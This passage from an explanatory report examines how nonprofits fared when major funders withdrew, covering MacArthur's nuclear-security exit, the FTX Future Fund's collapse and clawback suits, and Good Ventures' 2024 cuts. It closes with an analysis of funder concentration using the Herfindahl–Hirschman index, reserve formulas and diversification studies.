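The consortium has gained a fifth named member, the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, and planned a second call for proposals for spring 2026. But the field still depends heavily on one foundation. Carnegie, which has since renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, is now the largest private funder of nuclear security, and losing it would probably hurt the field more than losing MacArthur did.

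MacArthur still has plenty of money. In September 2026, the foundation extended a temporary increase in its giving, which should add about $190 million over 2027 and 2028 (Palfrey, 2026, *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*). That amount would have paid for the old nuclear program for more than 12 years. The foundation's listed priorities include climate change, criminal justice, local news and artificial intelligence, but not nuclear weapons.

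MacArthur has, however, returned to a related field. In *Reimagining Peace*, Palfrey introduced a Peace Program to strengthen organizations working on peace and security. National Record's *MacArthur Foundation launches global peace program to rebuild conflict prevention ecosystem* reports that the program followed two years of consultation and that the foundation will hire a director to shape its strategy. Some former nuclear grantees may eventually qualify, but the program's emphasis is on preventing conflict. Because its strategy is still undecided, it can't help organizations that have already let their specialists go.

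### Was MacArthur right to go?

A minority thought the cautious, step-by-step approach to arms control had failed. Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons, argued this in *Why nuclear arms control is dead*, published in The Hill. He listed seven other foundations that had "evidently" reached the same conclusion, and called for directly challenging the belief that nuclear weapons keep countries safe.

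The list is weak evidence. W. Alton Jones dissolved without giving a reason, and Hewlett left partly because its own priorities had changed. Skoll, also on the list, told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that it had no plans to change its work on nuclear proliferation and arms control. Wilson's claim about results is better supported, since the treaty system did weaken while MacArthur was spending $100 million to protect it. But it might have weakened more without the grants, and the evaluators credited grantees with slowing the damage.

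A better argument for leaving is that presidents and legislatures make the most important decisions in this field, and the assessment found that outside groups had little influence over them when politics turned hostile. A foundation could reasonably conclude that $15 million a year would do more good elsewhere, but the assessment did not compare nuclear grants with anything else. It supported giving up the 2030 goal, which is a much smaller step than leaving the field.

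The final evaluation found that the same people had led the field for decades, which gives some support to the hope that an exit would renew it. But the people grantees described as leaving early were newcomers, whose jobs were less secure than those of the leaders they might have replaced. The field also had no shortage of proposals by 2026, when the consortium turned down more than 97% of applications.

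## The FTX Future Fund, 2022: grants that vanished overnight

The FTX Future Fund's grantees had no warning, whereas MacArthur's nuclear grantees had about three years to prepare. The fund opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including biosecurity and AI safety, and its staff resigned on November 10 that year. Some grantees never received money that the fund had promised them. Others had to give money back, in at least one case after it had gone to other charities.

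### Nine months of fast grants

The fund was part of the philanthropy of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. His fortune was once estimated at $22 billion or more. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

The Future Fund gave money away very quickly. A three-week public call drew more than 1,700 applications, and staff decided on most of them within about two weeks. The fund also tried regranting, in which chosen people decide who receives the money. More than 100 regrantors had budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Staff approved one grant within 24 hours so that a law student could take a job in biosecurity policy instead of an offer from a law firm.

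By mid-June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its own update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). About $30 million of this, in 30 grants, went to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants totaled $30 million in all of 2024. But the FTX fund's figure includes a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine, so nonprofits and researchers received at most about $20 million. Regranting accounted for only about $1 million of the biosecurity total.

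The fund had awarded $160 million by September 1. Its staff resigned in an open letter on November 10 (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The FTX Future Fund team wrote that it could no longer process grants and would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments.

The exact amount that went unpaid is unclear. Press reports give a figure of about $90 million, which could be either the paid or the unpaid part of the $160 million total. The other part would be about $70 million, so roughly half the money never arrived in either case. The total may overstate what grantees were counting on, because at least one organization turned down the fund's offer.

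Individuals lost funding as well as organizations. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes researchers at leading universities who still had not received their promised funds five months later. One doctoral student had dropped out of Cambridge.

### The rescue

Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for these grantees to turn, since it funded the same subjects and had no money in FTX. But its capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, while its spending had been rising, and it now had many more applicants. It announced that it would raise its standard for grants and pause most new commitments in biosecurity, AI risk and related community building for about a month. It promised to honor existing commitments and keep making urgent grants.

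Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees in those three fields. They could apply if promised money had not arrived, or if they wanted to set aside money they had received to return it to FTX's creditors. People expecting a regrant from an organization that had lost its own grant could also apply. This mattered for grantmakers such as Longview, which had been relying on the fund for its nuclear program.

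Open Philanthropy judged these applications by the same rising standard as any others, though it gave some weight to stability, and it warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. Applicants with no urgent deadline could expect to wait six weeks or longer. The form was short, and one applicant reported being asked for the material already sent to the Future Fund and told not to write anything new.

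Commenters on Open Philanthropy's announcement disagreed about the higher standard. Some thought Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year or so, because the people and projects were as good as they had been a week earlier but there was much less money to support them. Others replied that FTX's approval didn't show that a project was worth funding. For projects that fell below the standard and had little chance of finding another donor, they preferred three-month exit grants to help people move on, because another year of support would only delay closure. The disagreement depended a lot on whether new donors would appear soon enough for temporary support to save good organizations. In nuclear security, the next substantial joint effort did not come until 2025.

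Open Philanthropy never published a single total for the rescue. It lists $753,162 for career transitions of affected individuals, but it recorded grants to organizations separately, among its other grants. According to Stern, who worked at Open Philanthropy, other donors considering gifts of more than $250,000 could either pay into its effort or ask to see particular applications. Stern noted that paying into the effort would in effect replace some of Open Philanthropy's own spending. A donor who wanted to increase the total was therefore probably better off choosing applications directly.

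### What happened to three biosecurity grantees

SecureBio had won $1.2 million in the open call to hire several key staff for its work on DNA screening, early warning and protective equipment. It is not clear how much of this arrived before the collapse. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,420,937 over three years for SecureBio's research, or about $474,000 a year. This was probably in November 2022, because Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio pathogen early warning project*, which describes a later $570,000 grant, mentions earlier support from that month. Open Philanthropy may have been considering the $1.4 million grant before FTX failed, so it wasn't necessarily a response to the collapse. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) describes $4 million in general support two years later. That is about $1.3 million a year, nearly three times the annual rate of the earlier research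 grant.

The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, had a $400,000 FTX grant for work on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. It was in a much safer position because Open Philanthropy had supported it since at least September 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Council on Strategic Risks biosecurity fellowship* lists grants of $2.9 million over two years, $326,500, and $6.53 million over three years. Even if the council lost the entire FTX grant, the loss was less than a third of what the two-year grant provided each year.

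ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had the clearest loss. It was due to receive $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemic preparedness, bioterrorism and the origins of COVID-19. It received the first payment in February 2022, but the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold within days of the bankruptcy. If the three payments were equal, about $3.3 million was unpaid. ProPublica told its staff it would continue the work with other resources, which was easier for a newsroom that covers many subjects than for a small biosecurity group.

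ProPublica's grant came from Building a Stronger Future, a family foundation that Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother, rather than from the Future Fund. An organization with grants from both would still have depended on a single fortune.

After the rescue, biosecurity depended more on Open Philanthropy. For nine months, groups that Open Philanthropy turned down could apply to another funder of similar size. Now they had no such alternative, and Open Philanthropy had just raised its standard. But the two funders had never been fully independent. The Future Fund's chief executive had worked at Open Philanthropy, and the fund thanked Open Philanthropy staff for their help with its grants. The fund also expected that most of the best grants its own staff found would have been funded anyway. It was more useful as a second source of money for projects that came through regrantors, most of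 which it said it would not otherwise have known about.

### How a gift can become a debt

When a company files for bankruptcy, its remaining assets form an estate, which a court supervises for the benefit of creditors. The estate can also make a legal demand for the return of money the company paid out before it failed. This is called a clawback, and US law offers two main kinds.

A preference claim usually covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, here from mid-August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying some creditors at the expense of others. If FTX had settled one supplier's old bill while ignoring everyone else's, the estate could try to recover the payment. Preference claims don't fit gifts very well, because a donor usually owes the recipient nothing. A payment due under a binding grant agreement is a harder case, since it may count as a debt.

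A fraudulent-transfer claim reaches back two years under federal law, and further under some state laws. The estate can win by showing that the company moved the money to cheat its creditors. It can also win without proving bad intent if the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A gift easily meets the second condition, because a grantee's research puts no money back into FTX's accounts, even if it benefits the world. The estate can win even if the recipient knew of no wrongdoing. Because the Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, the two-year period covered every grant it made.

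The estate often begins with a letter demanding repayment, and the grantee can then negotiate. If they don't agree, the estate can sue. A grantee that ignores the lawsuit will probably lose by default, even if it had a good defense. The estate can sometimes pursue an organization to which the grantee passed the money. The estate would find it much harder to recover salaries, since employees gave their work in exchange.

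Suppose a biosecurity group received $600,000 from the fund in March 2022 and had spent $500,000 of it on salaries by November. It also has $250,000 that other donors gave for next year's work, for a total of $350,000. If the estate demands the full $600,000 and wins, the group can't pay. If the group settles for half, it hands over the last $100,000 of the FTX grant and $200,000 of the other donors' money, which goes to FTX's creditors. That leaves $50,000 for next year's work. If the other donors had restricted their gifts to particular projects, the group might not be able to use that money for a settlement.

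GiveWell also received $1.5 million of FTX money, through an intermediary, and directed all of it to its recommended charities in May 2022. The FTX estate later proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell agreed, partly to protect the charities from having to return anything, and repaid $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds two years after directing the money to them.

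Some grantees asked Open Philanthropy to guarantee them against clawbacks. A guarantee might have been cheap, since many grantees would never face a claim, and it would have let them get on with their work. But a commenter on the call for applications pointed out that people are more likely to sue a defendant who is insured. A bankruptcy estate may not bother to sue a small nonprofit that has no money, but it has much more reason to if a billionaire's foundation has promised to pay. Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to offer a guarantee, and told worried grantees to apply for ordinary funding instead.

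### What the estate recovered

The estate had until November 2024 to file claims. By April 2023 no Future Fund grantee had received a formal demand letter, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. But grantees holding FTX money still didn't know whether they could keep it, and Howcroft found that some were trying to return it before anyone could order them to.

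The largest known charity settlement came from Effective Ventures, then the legal home of several effective altruism organizations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the career advice service 80,000 Hours. Its British and American charities paid the estate $26,786,503, an amount equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. Effective Ventures said that the money either had come from FTX or had the original donor's approval for this use, so new donations would not pay for the settlement. It also decided to turn its projects into separate organizations, partly because the collapse had made the drawbacks of keeping them together more obvious. A claim over one project's grant could threaten the others while they shared a legal home. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay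 millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* quotes accounts that name individual donors and Open Philanthropy as the charity's main sources of income.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money after settlement talks. GiveWell paid about 42% of the original grant, though the intermediary was asked to contribute as well. These are too few cases to establish a typical repayment rate.

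Other disputes went to court. In May 2024 the estate filed a fraudulent-transfer suit against the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and office space used by AI safety researchers (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). Two months later a Berkeley nonprofit, evidently the center, asked the court to dismiss a $5 million claim as "fatally flawed" (Lever, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*, 2024). On November 8, 2024, just before the deadline for new cases, the estate sued the nonprofit behind Nonlinear, an AI safety group, for $571,000 (OffshoreAlert, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies*, 2024).

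The deadline removed most of the legal risk for grantees whom the estate had not sued. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post for former grantees, describes the remaining risk to people outside the United States with large grants as probably hypothetical. One recipient of a small grant replied that they had since donated the whole amount to other charities, which did not repay FTX's customers.

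In a related dispute, the FTX estate tried to recover $650,000 of bonus pay that a former employee wanted to go to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that advocates for volunteers in medical trials (Perera, 2025, *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation*). The estate lost in January 2026 and announced an appeal (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay*).

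### What due diligence could have caught

At least one organization refused the money. The Future Fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes research and data on global problems. Its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had rejected the grant after due diligence and other checks. He did not say what the checks had found. The trustees may have seen signs of trouble at FTX, or they may have been wary of cryptocurrency or of the grant's conditions.

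Few grantees could realistically have discovered the fraud. FTX's professional investors missed it, even though they had far more access and far more money at stake. Effective Ventures commissioned an investigation by the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

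But grantees could have seen that the money was risky without suspecting fraud. Bankman-Fried's wealth came from a young company in a volatile and lightly regulated industry. Critics also pointed to Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform BitMEX, who had donated to effective altruist causes before US prosecutors charged him in 2020 with failing to guard against money laundering. He later pleaded guilty.

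A grantee's most useful question was probably where the money for its later payments was held. If a foundation already holds that money in safe assets, the grant may still arrive even if the donor's company loses most of its value. If the money depends on the company's future success, only the first payment of a three-year grant is in hand, and the other two are promises. Asking for everything in advance would have reduced the risk of missed payments but left the grantee with more money to lose in a clawback.

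The Future Fund had awarded $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had listed the "loss of major donors" as a significant risk in its filings with the British charity regulator. The Centre planned to manage this risk through better systems and financial forecasting. Forecasting can help when a donor reduces its grants slowly, but FTX went from apparently healthy to bankrupt in little more than a week. An organization could protect itself only by keeping reserves and by not hiring permanent staff on the basis of grant payments it had not yet received.

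## Good Ventures, 2024: leaving parts of a field

In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several small areas of work, even though it planned to increase its giving overall. It closed no programs, but some grantees lost at least half their income and found that the people who had recommended their grants could not protect their funding.

### What Good Ventures announced

Good Ventures wrote that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. It had already told the affected grantees. It apologized to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

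Good Ventures kept funding biosecurity, and none of the confirmed cuts fell within it. But a 10% limit on cuts would not have protected any particular biosecurity group. Biosecurity grants totaled $30 million in 2024, so a cut within the limit could have approached $3 million, about twice what SecureBio received each year in general support.

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas. Grantees have confirmed two: wild animal welfare and the welfare of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post of June 14, Berger (2024) gave another example, research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this as a new focus area, but Good Ventures declined to fund it. Good Ventures also stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone Infrastructure, which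 runs the online forum LessWrong.

The head of Leaf, a small educational organization, said it was short of money partly because Open Philanthropy no longer funded community building aimed at minors. That decision may have been separate from Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024.

### Why Moskovitz wanted fewer causes

Good Ventures explained that it had added causes quickly and that each one took up its leaders' time. It wanted to concentrate on work where they felt "more bought in". Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the discussion below Berger's *An update from Good Ventures*. He first agreed with a comment that named public reputation as a key factor, then withdrew his reply because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He asked people to quote rather than paraphrase him.

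He wrote that he spent some energy on almost every cause, and that when he lacked conviction this was "a harder expenditure from a resource I consider finite". For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about it "take the wheel".

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did. He wrote that people in San Francisco disliked Good Ventures for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. The only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin, and Moskovitz had not voted for him. But he called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" for the decision, and described energy, attention, stress and political influence as "more finite than capital". He wrote "I don't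 want to be responsible for that community anymore" about the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and discusses reasoning and AI risk, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

Several critics thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism. One asked why research on digital minds would take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that the new policy was closer to a "blacklist" than a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone works on AI safety, which Good Ventures was still funding, yet it could no longer receive a grant. He thought the policy ruled out certain methods, associations and conclusions, and would discourage people from following arguments that lead to unpopular views.

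Moskovitz accepted that the cuts were broad. He wrote that he had started with "a scalpel" but could not predict from his first impression of a grant whether he would later regret it. Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned work that Good Ventures would continue to fund. This suggests the cuts were not only about publicity, although Moskovitz replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of PR.

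As critics said, a shortage of time cannot explain which areas Good Ventures chose to leave. But Good Ventures had not given time as its only reason in its announcement, and a shortage of time is hard to separate from doubts about the grants, because defending a grant takes more effort if you doubt that it was a good idea. Whichever reason mattered more, the affected grantees could not have kept their funding by doing better work.

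### The donor and its adviser

Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, but it could always reject them. Moskovitz wrote that he had "deferred for a really long time", and one commenter recalled that grantees mostly saw Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as a single "aggregate blob".

After June 2024, Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and promotes research on wild animals' welfare, heard from several sources that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective. In a passage quoted by Pollock in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, Lightcone told donors that most of the relevant Open Philanthropy staff thought LessWrong was well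 worth funding. This is Lightcone's own account, given while it was raising money.

Lightcone's losses came only partly from the donor. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* (2023) describes grants of $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and some new projects. The adviser had therefore begun to withdraw from part of Lightcone's work a year earlier.

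Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would no longer be able to make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but said "huge" was a matter of judgment. Moskovitz explained why he had stopped deferring to Open Philanthropy: "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."

A grantee in this arrangement has to satisfy both the adviser and the donor but usually deals only with the adviser. A program officer's enthusiasm is good evidence of what the adviser thinks, but much weaker evidence of what the donor will think in three years, especially if the donor has never looked closely at the subject. The grantee can at least ask whether the donor has considered its kind of work and actively supports it, or has only not objected so far.

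### What a small cut did to grantees

Open Philanthropy was giving Wild Animal Initiative about $2 million a year, roughly half its budget. Shrimp Welfare Project, which provides equipment to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, got 80–90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to its answer in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024).

The affected groups had time to prepare. *Wild Animal Initiative has urgent need for more funding* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy would pay out its existing $6 million grant, which ran until June 2026. But a commenter on Berger's post compared the exit to a mass layoff, for which US rules require more notice because many people with similar skills start looking for work at once. Every wild animal group that lost Good Ventures' money would likewise be approaching the same few donors at the same time.

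Much of the relief came from the Navigation Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb that had launched the year before. It made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, all the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal program could no longer fund. This supports Habryka's argument that unusual ideas had drawn donors such as McCaleb to the community, but Moskovitz doubted that those donors' interest depended on his funding.

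For Wild Animal Initiative, the rescue was worth about $1 million, to cover the six months between the end of its old grant and the end of 2026. In its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024), it calculated that this would extend its runway by three months at current spending, or by five if it cut its budget by 40%. It thought the Navigation Fund would probably renew for 2027 but probably not for 2028, and aimed to manage without either funder by the end of 2027. Shrimp Welfare Project gained about a year. Both organizations had replaced one dominant funder with another, and both new commitments were due to run out in December 2026.

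Rethink Priorities, which does research on AI, global health and animals, was less dependent on the lost money. In 2024 it had 61 permanent staff and expected to spend $10.3 million, a quarter of it on animal welfare. It reported that November that Open Philanthropy had paid for most of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy would keep funding Rethink Priorities' main farmed animal research at the same level, but not projects on invertebrates or wild animals.

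The Navigation Fund agreed to sustain Rethink's insect work through 2026, but not its work on shrimp or wild animals. The size of the remaining funding gap is uncertain. Wild Animal Initiative wrote in an update that Open Philanthropy had not been giving Rethink money for its wild animal program, which conflicts with Rethink's account. If the update is right, most of the loss was in invertebrate research.

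*Rethink Priorities funding needs* (2024) gives a target of $920,000 to keep the nine-person animal team going for at least 12 months. That was about 9% of Rethink's total spending but more than a third of its spending on animal work. An organization with several lines of work can survive a cut like this, but researchers in the affected area may still lose their jobs. Rethink also said that large funders were "backing off" from its work in new research areas, which made individual donors more important.

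Smaller recipients had less help. Leaf knew of no funder that had stepped in. By November 2024, the Arthropoda Foundation, which exists to coordinate and support funding for insect welfare scientists, had not replaced all the money those scientists had lost.

### The search for other donors

Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI and biosecurity. He argued for bringing in more donors, who would provide money if Good Ventures left and might make it less likely to leave by sharing the work of overseeing and defending a field.

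Open Philanthropy had always intended to advise other donors, but only after it had found enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets. Berger wrote that the June decision brought this plan forward. In December 2024 it hired its first director of partnerships. Its first large joint fund, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, raised $104 million from Good Ventures, the Gates Foundation and others to spend over four years on reducing lead poisoning. Berger reported in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy also advised donors on choosing causes, and had given dozens of them recommendations for individual grants worth tens of millions of dollars. In November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving.

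The Lead Exposure Action Fund is a success, but its money is only for work on lead. Outsiders also can't easily see which gaps other donors have filled. Berger noted that Open Philanthropy's public database generally left out grants from donors other than Good Ventures.

Habryka doubted that a new donor could get independent advice from Open Philanthropy. He expected critics to keep associating its grants with Moskovitz, which would give its staff a reason to avoid recommending anything that might embarrass him. He thought a new donor with more than about $200 million would do better to back a separate organization, perhaps with some of the same staff. Moskovitz replied that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources" and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

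Both were probably right. More donors would weaken Good Ventures' influence over its adviser, as Moskovitz hoped, but only once they gave enough for the adviser to survive without Good Ventures. In 2025 Good Ventures still provided roughly four-fifths of the money. Coefficient Giving can recommend work that Good Ventures won't fund, but it can't ignore Good Ventures' wishes.

### A partial return

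On October 1, 2025, less than 16 months after the announcement, Berger posted that Good Ventures was open again to funding some of the work it had ruled out. It would consider research on the moral status of AI systems. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. Berger did not mention wild animals or invertebrates.

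In the November 2024 discussion of lost funding, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund anything associated with the American right. One reply called an earlier version of this claim false, and another commenter pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to the American Conservative Union. Berger's later reference to right-of-center policy suggests that there had been some restriction, though not necessarily one as strict as Habryka described.

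Berger did not consider the change "a huge update", because Open Philanthropy could by then take many such proposals to other donors. The change could matter a lot more to an organization that had already laid off staff. Suppose a group spends $1 million a year, gets half of it from a funder that leaves, and has $500,000 in reserve. If it keeps everyone, the reserve covers the shortfall for 12 months, which isn't long enough if the funder returns after 16. If the group instead cuts its spending to $600,000, the reserve lasts five years, but the staff it laid off will probably have found other jobs by the time the funder returns. It then has to recruit and train new people, who may reasonably worry that the funder will leave again.

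The managers can't know which choice is better, because they don't know whether the funder will return. A vague hope of renewal can do harm if it leads them to delay cuts until the reserve is nearly gone. A funder that might reconsider could help by setting a deadline for its decision. The funder could also cover the salaries of a few key people until then, which would cost far less than rebuilding the team.

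Wild Animal Initiative had prepared for this problem to some extent. It had expanded its grants to academic researchers with Open Philanthropy's money partly because it could stop them without laying off its own staff. When the money ended, it expected to cut the grants by 50–80% and keep most or all of its employees. Outside researchers would bear most of the loss, and fewer new people would enter the field, but the organization would still have the staff to expand the program again if another large funder appeared.

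## Dependence on one funder: how to measure it and whether diversifying helps

Good Ventures' withdrawal put most of Shrimp Welfare Project's income at risk, but only part of one program at Rethink Priorities. Advance notice and financial reserves also mattered, but the severity of the problem depended mostly on the share of income at risk. That share also affects how an organization behaves while its funder is still paying.

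### How a funder gains influence

Whoever controls resources that an organization needs and can't produce itself gains influence over it, and gains more if the organization has few other sources. This is the core of resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978. Nonprofit Quarterly, a magazine for nonprofit managers, says this is difficult for charities because they exist to serve one group of people but have to satisfy another, their funders.

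A director who gets 80% of the budget from one foundation may drop a project because the foundation might dislike it, even if the foundation has made no threat. *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, Choi's 2025 dissertation, cites research finding that Cambodian nonprofits with more varied funding were less open to donor influence. Other research found that US nonprofits that relied more on government money tended to have less independent boards. Neither result proves that dependence was the cause, because organizations that care about independence may both look for more donors and resist pressure better.

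Funders become more powerful when money is scarce, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed.

Pfeffer and Salancik proposed five ways to reduce dependence: mergers, joint ventures, board appointments, political action and changes of chief executive. *Resource Dependence Theory*, by Hillman, Withers and Collins, reviews 30 years of research on these five. Mergers are uncommon among nonprofits, and they only help if the partners have different funders. If two biosecurity groups of equal size each get 80% of their income from the same foundation, the merged group still gets 80% from it. If each gets 80% from a different foundation, each foundation supplies 40% of the merged group's income. Nonprofits more often look for additional sources of income.

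### Measuring concentration

Revenue concentration is the sum of the squared shares of income:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first donor's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. Economists call this the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure competition in markets. It equals 1 if all the money comes from one donor and 1/n if n donors give equal amounts.

An organization that gets 80% of its income from one donor and 10% from each of two others has an index of 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. An organization with five equal donors has an index of 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same index. For the first organization this is about 1.5, although it has three donors.

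Squaring the shares makes the index a measure of risk. If each donor has the same chance p of leaving in a given year, and donors leave independently, the organization loses on average a share p of its income, however that income is divided. But the variance of the loss, which measures how far it tends to be from that average, is p(1 − p)H, so halving the index H halves the variance.

If p is 10%, both organizations lose an average of 10% of their income a year. The first has a 10% chance of losing at least half, because this happens whenever its main donor leaves. The second loses that much only if at least three of its five donors leave in the same year, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening. But the second has small losses more often, since the chance that at least one donor leaves is 41% with five donors and 27% with three.

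The index can also mislead. With two equal donors it is 0.50, which looks better than 0.66, but the organization has a 19% chance of losing at least half its income because either donor might leave. It is better off only if it can survive on half its budget. In that case the main risk is losing both donors, which has just a 1% chance.

### When donors leave together

A common shock is one event that cuts several donors' giving at once, such as a market crash or a scandal that makes a whole field unattractive. The table adds a 5% yearly chance of a shock that removes every donor.

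| Donors | Index | Chance of losing at least half, independent departures only | Same chance with the common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 0.66 | 10% | 14.5% |
| Two equal | 0.50 | 19% | 23.1% |
| Five equal | 0.20 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Ten equal | 0.10 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Twenty equal | 0.05 | under 0.001% | 5.0% |

Moving from one dominant donor to five equal ones still cuts the risk by more than half. Going from five to twenty reduces the index by three quarters but the risk by less than one percentage point. The risk stays at or above 5% however many donors there are, because the shock alone removes all the income.

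Having some donors whom the shock doesn't reach helps much more. If the shock removes only two of the five, the chance of losing at least half the income falls to 2.2%, because one of the other three would also have to leave that year. If it removes three, the chance is 5.8% again, since those three supply 60% of the income. An organization should therefore try to keep less than half its income exposed to any single event.

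These probabilities are illustrations, and there have been too few funder exits in biosecurity to estimate the real ones. But two large donors to this field, Bankman-Fried and Good Ventures, both lost money in 2022. A fall in AI share prices could cause several of the newer donors to lose money at once.

### When a loss becomes a closure

An organization that loses a funder can draw on its reserves to replace the lost income. If its reserves would cover R months of full spending and it loses a share s of its income, the reserves last R/s months, provided it doesn't cut spending. With six months of reserves, an organization can continue for 30 months after losing a donor that provided 20% of its income, but for only seven and a half months if the donor provided 80%.

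Whether that is enough depends on how long it takes to replace the money. Call this T months, and let N be the months of notice during which the old grant continues. To avoid cuts, the organization needs reserves of at least

R = s × (T − N)

If replacing a donor takes 18 months and the donor leaves without notice, an organization needs 14.4 months of reserves to cover the loss of a donor that provides 80% of its funding, but only 3.6 months for one that provides 20%. A year's notice reduces these to 4.8 and 1.2 months. An organization that can't find more donors can therefore partly make up for it with larger reserves and longer notice.

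Cutting spending early also makes reserves last longer. An organization that loses 80% of its income and immediately cuts spending by 30% has an annual shortfall of half its old budget, so reserves equal to six months of its old spending last a year. Only unrestricted reserves count in these calculations.

A common shock makes the share lost larger, may come without notice, and increases T because everyone else in the field is applying to the same remaining donors.

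### What studies of charities have found

The arithmetic favors having several independent donors, but studies of real charities are much less clear. In 2019, Hung and Hager and, separately, Lu, Lin and Wang (*Does a More Diversified Revenue Structure Lead to Greater Financial Capacity*) published meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. According to Choi, both found that diversification had little or no effect on financial vulnerability.

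Hung and Hager told managers in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* that diversification helped in some studies, made no difference in others and did harm in the rest. Researchers had also used "financial health" to mean different things, including revenue growth, stability, assets and survival. An average effect close to zero could therefore hide benefits for some organizations and harm to others.

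Choi's own study followed 10,636 US nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and measured how far each one's revenue departed from its trend. Organizations with more varied income had more stable revenue before the recession that began in late 2007, but the study found no significant effect during and after it. One would expect this from a common shock, since donations, investment income and some government funding all fell.

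The benefit was modest even in good years. In a version of the analysis that treated 2008 and 2009 as the recession, moving from one type of income to a full spread lowered volatility before the recession by 0.156 percentage points, about a sixth of the 2004–2006 average of 0.986%. These percentages are small because Choi took the logarithm of revenue first, and the swings in dollars were much larger. Choi reports an effect of 0.108 points in the opposite direction during the recession and concludes that diversification made revenue less stable. But the 0.108 appears to be the change from the earlier effect. If so, diversification still reduced volatility during the recession, but only by about 0.05 points.

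The effects also differed by field. Choi's "public and social benefits" category, which includes advocacy and scientific research, is probably the closest to biosecurity policy groups. Organizations in that category benefited from diversification before the recession but not during it. After the recession, the more diversified ones had less stable revenue.

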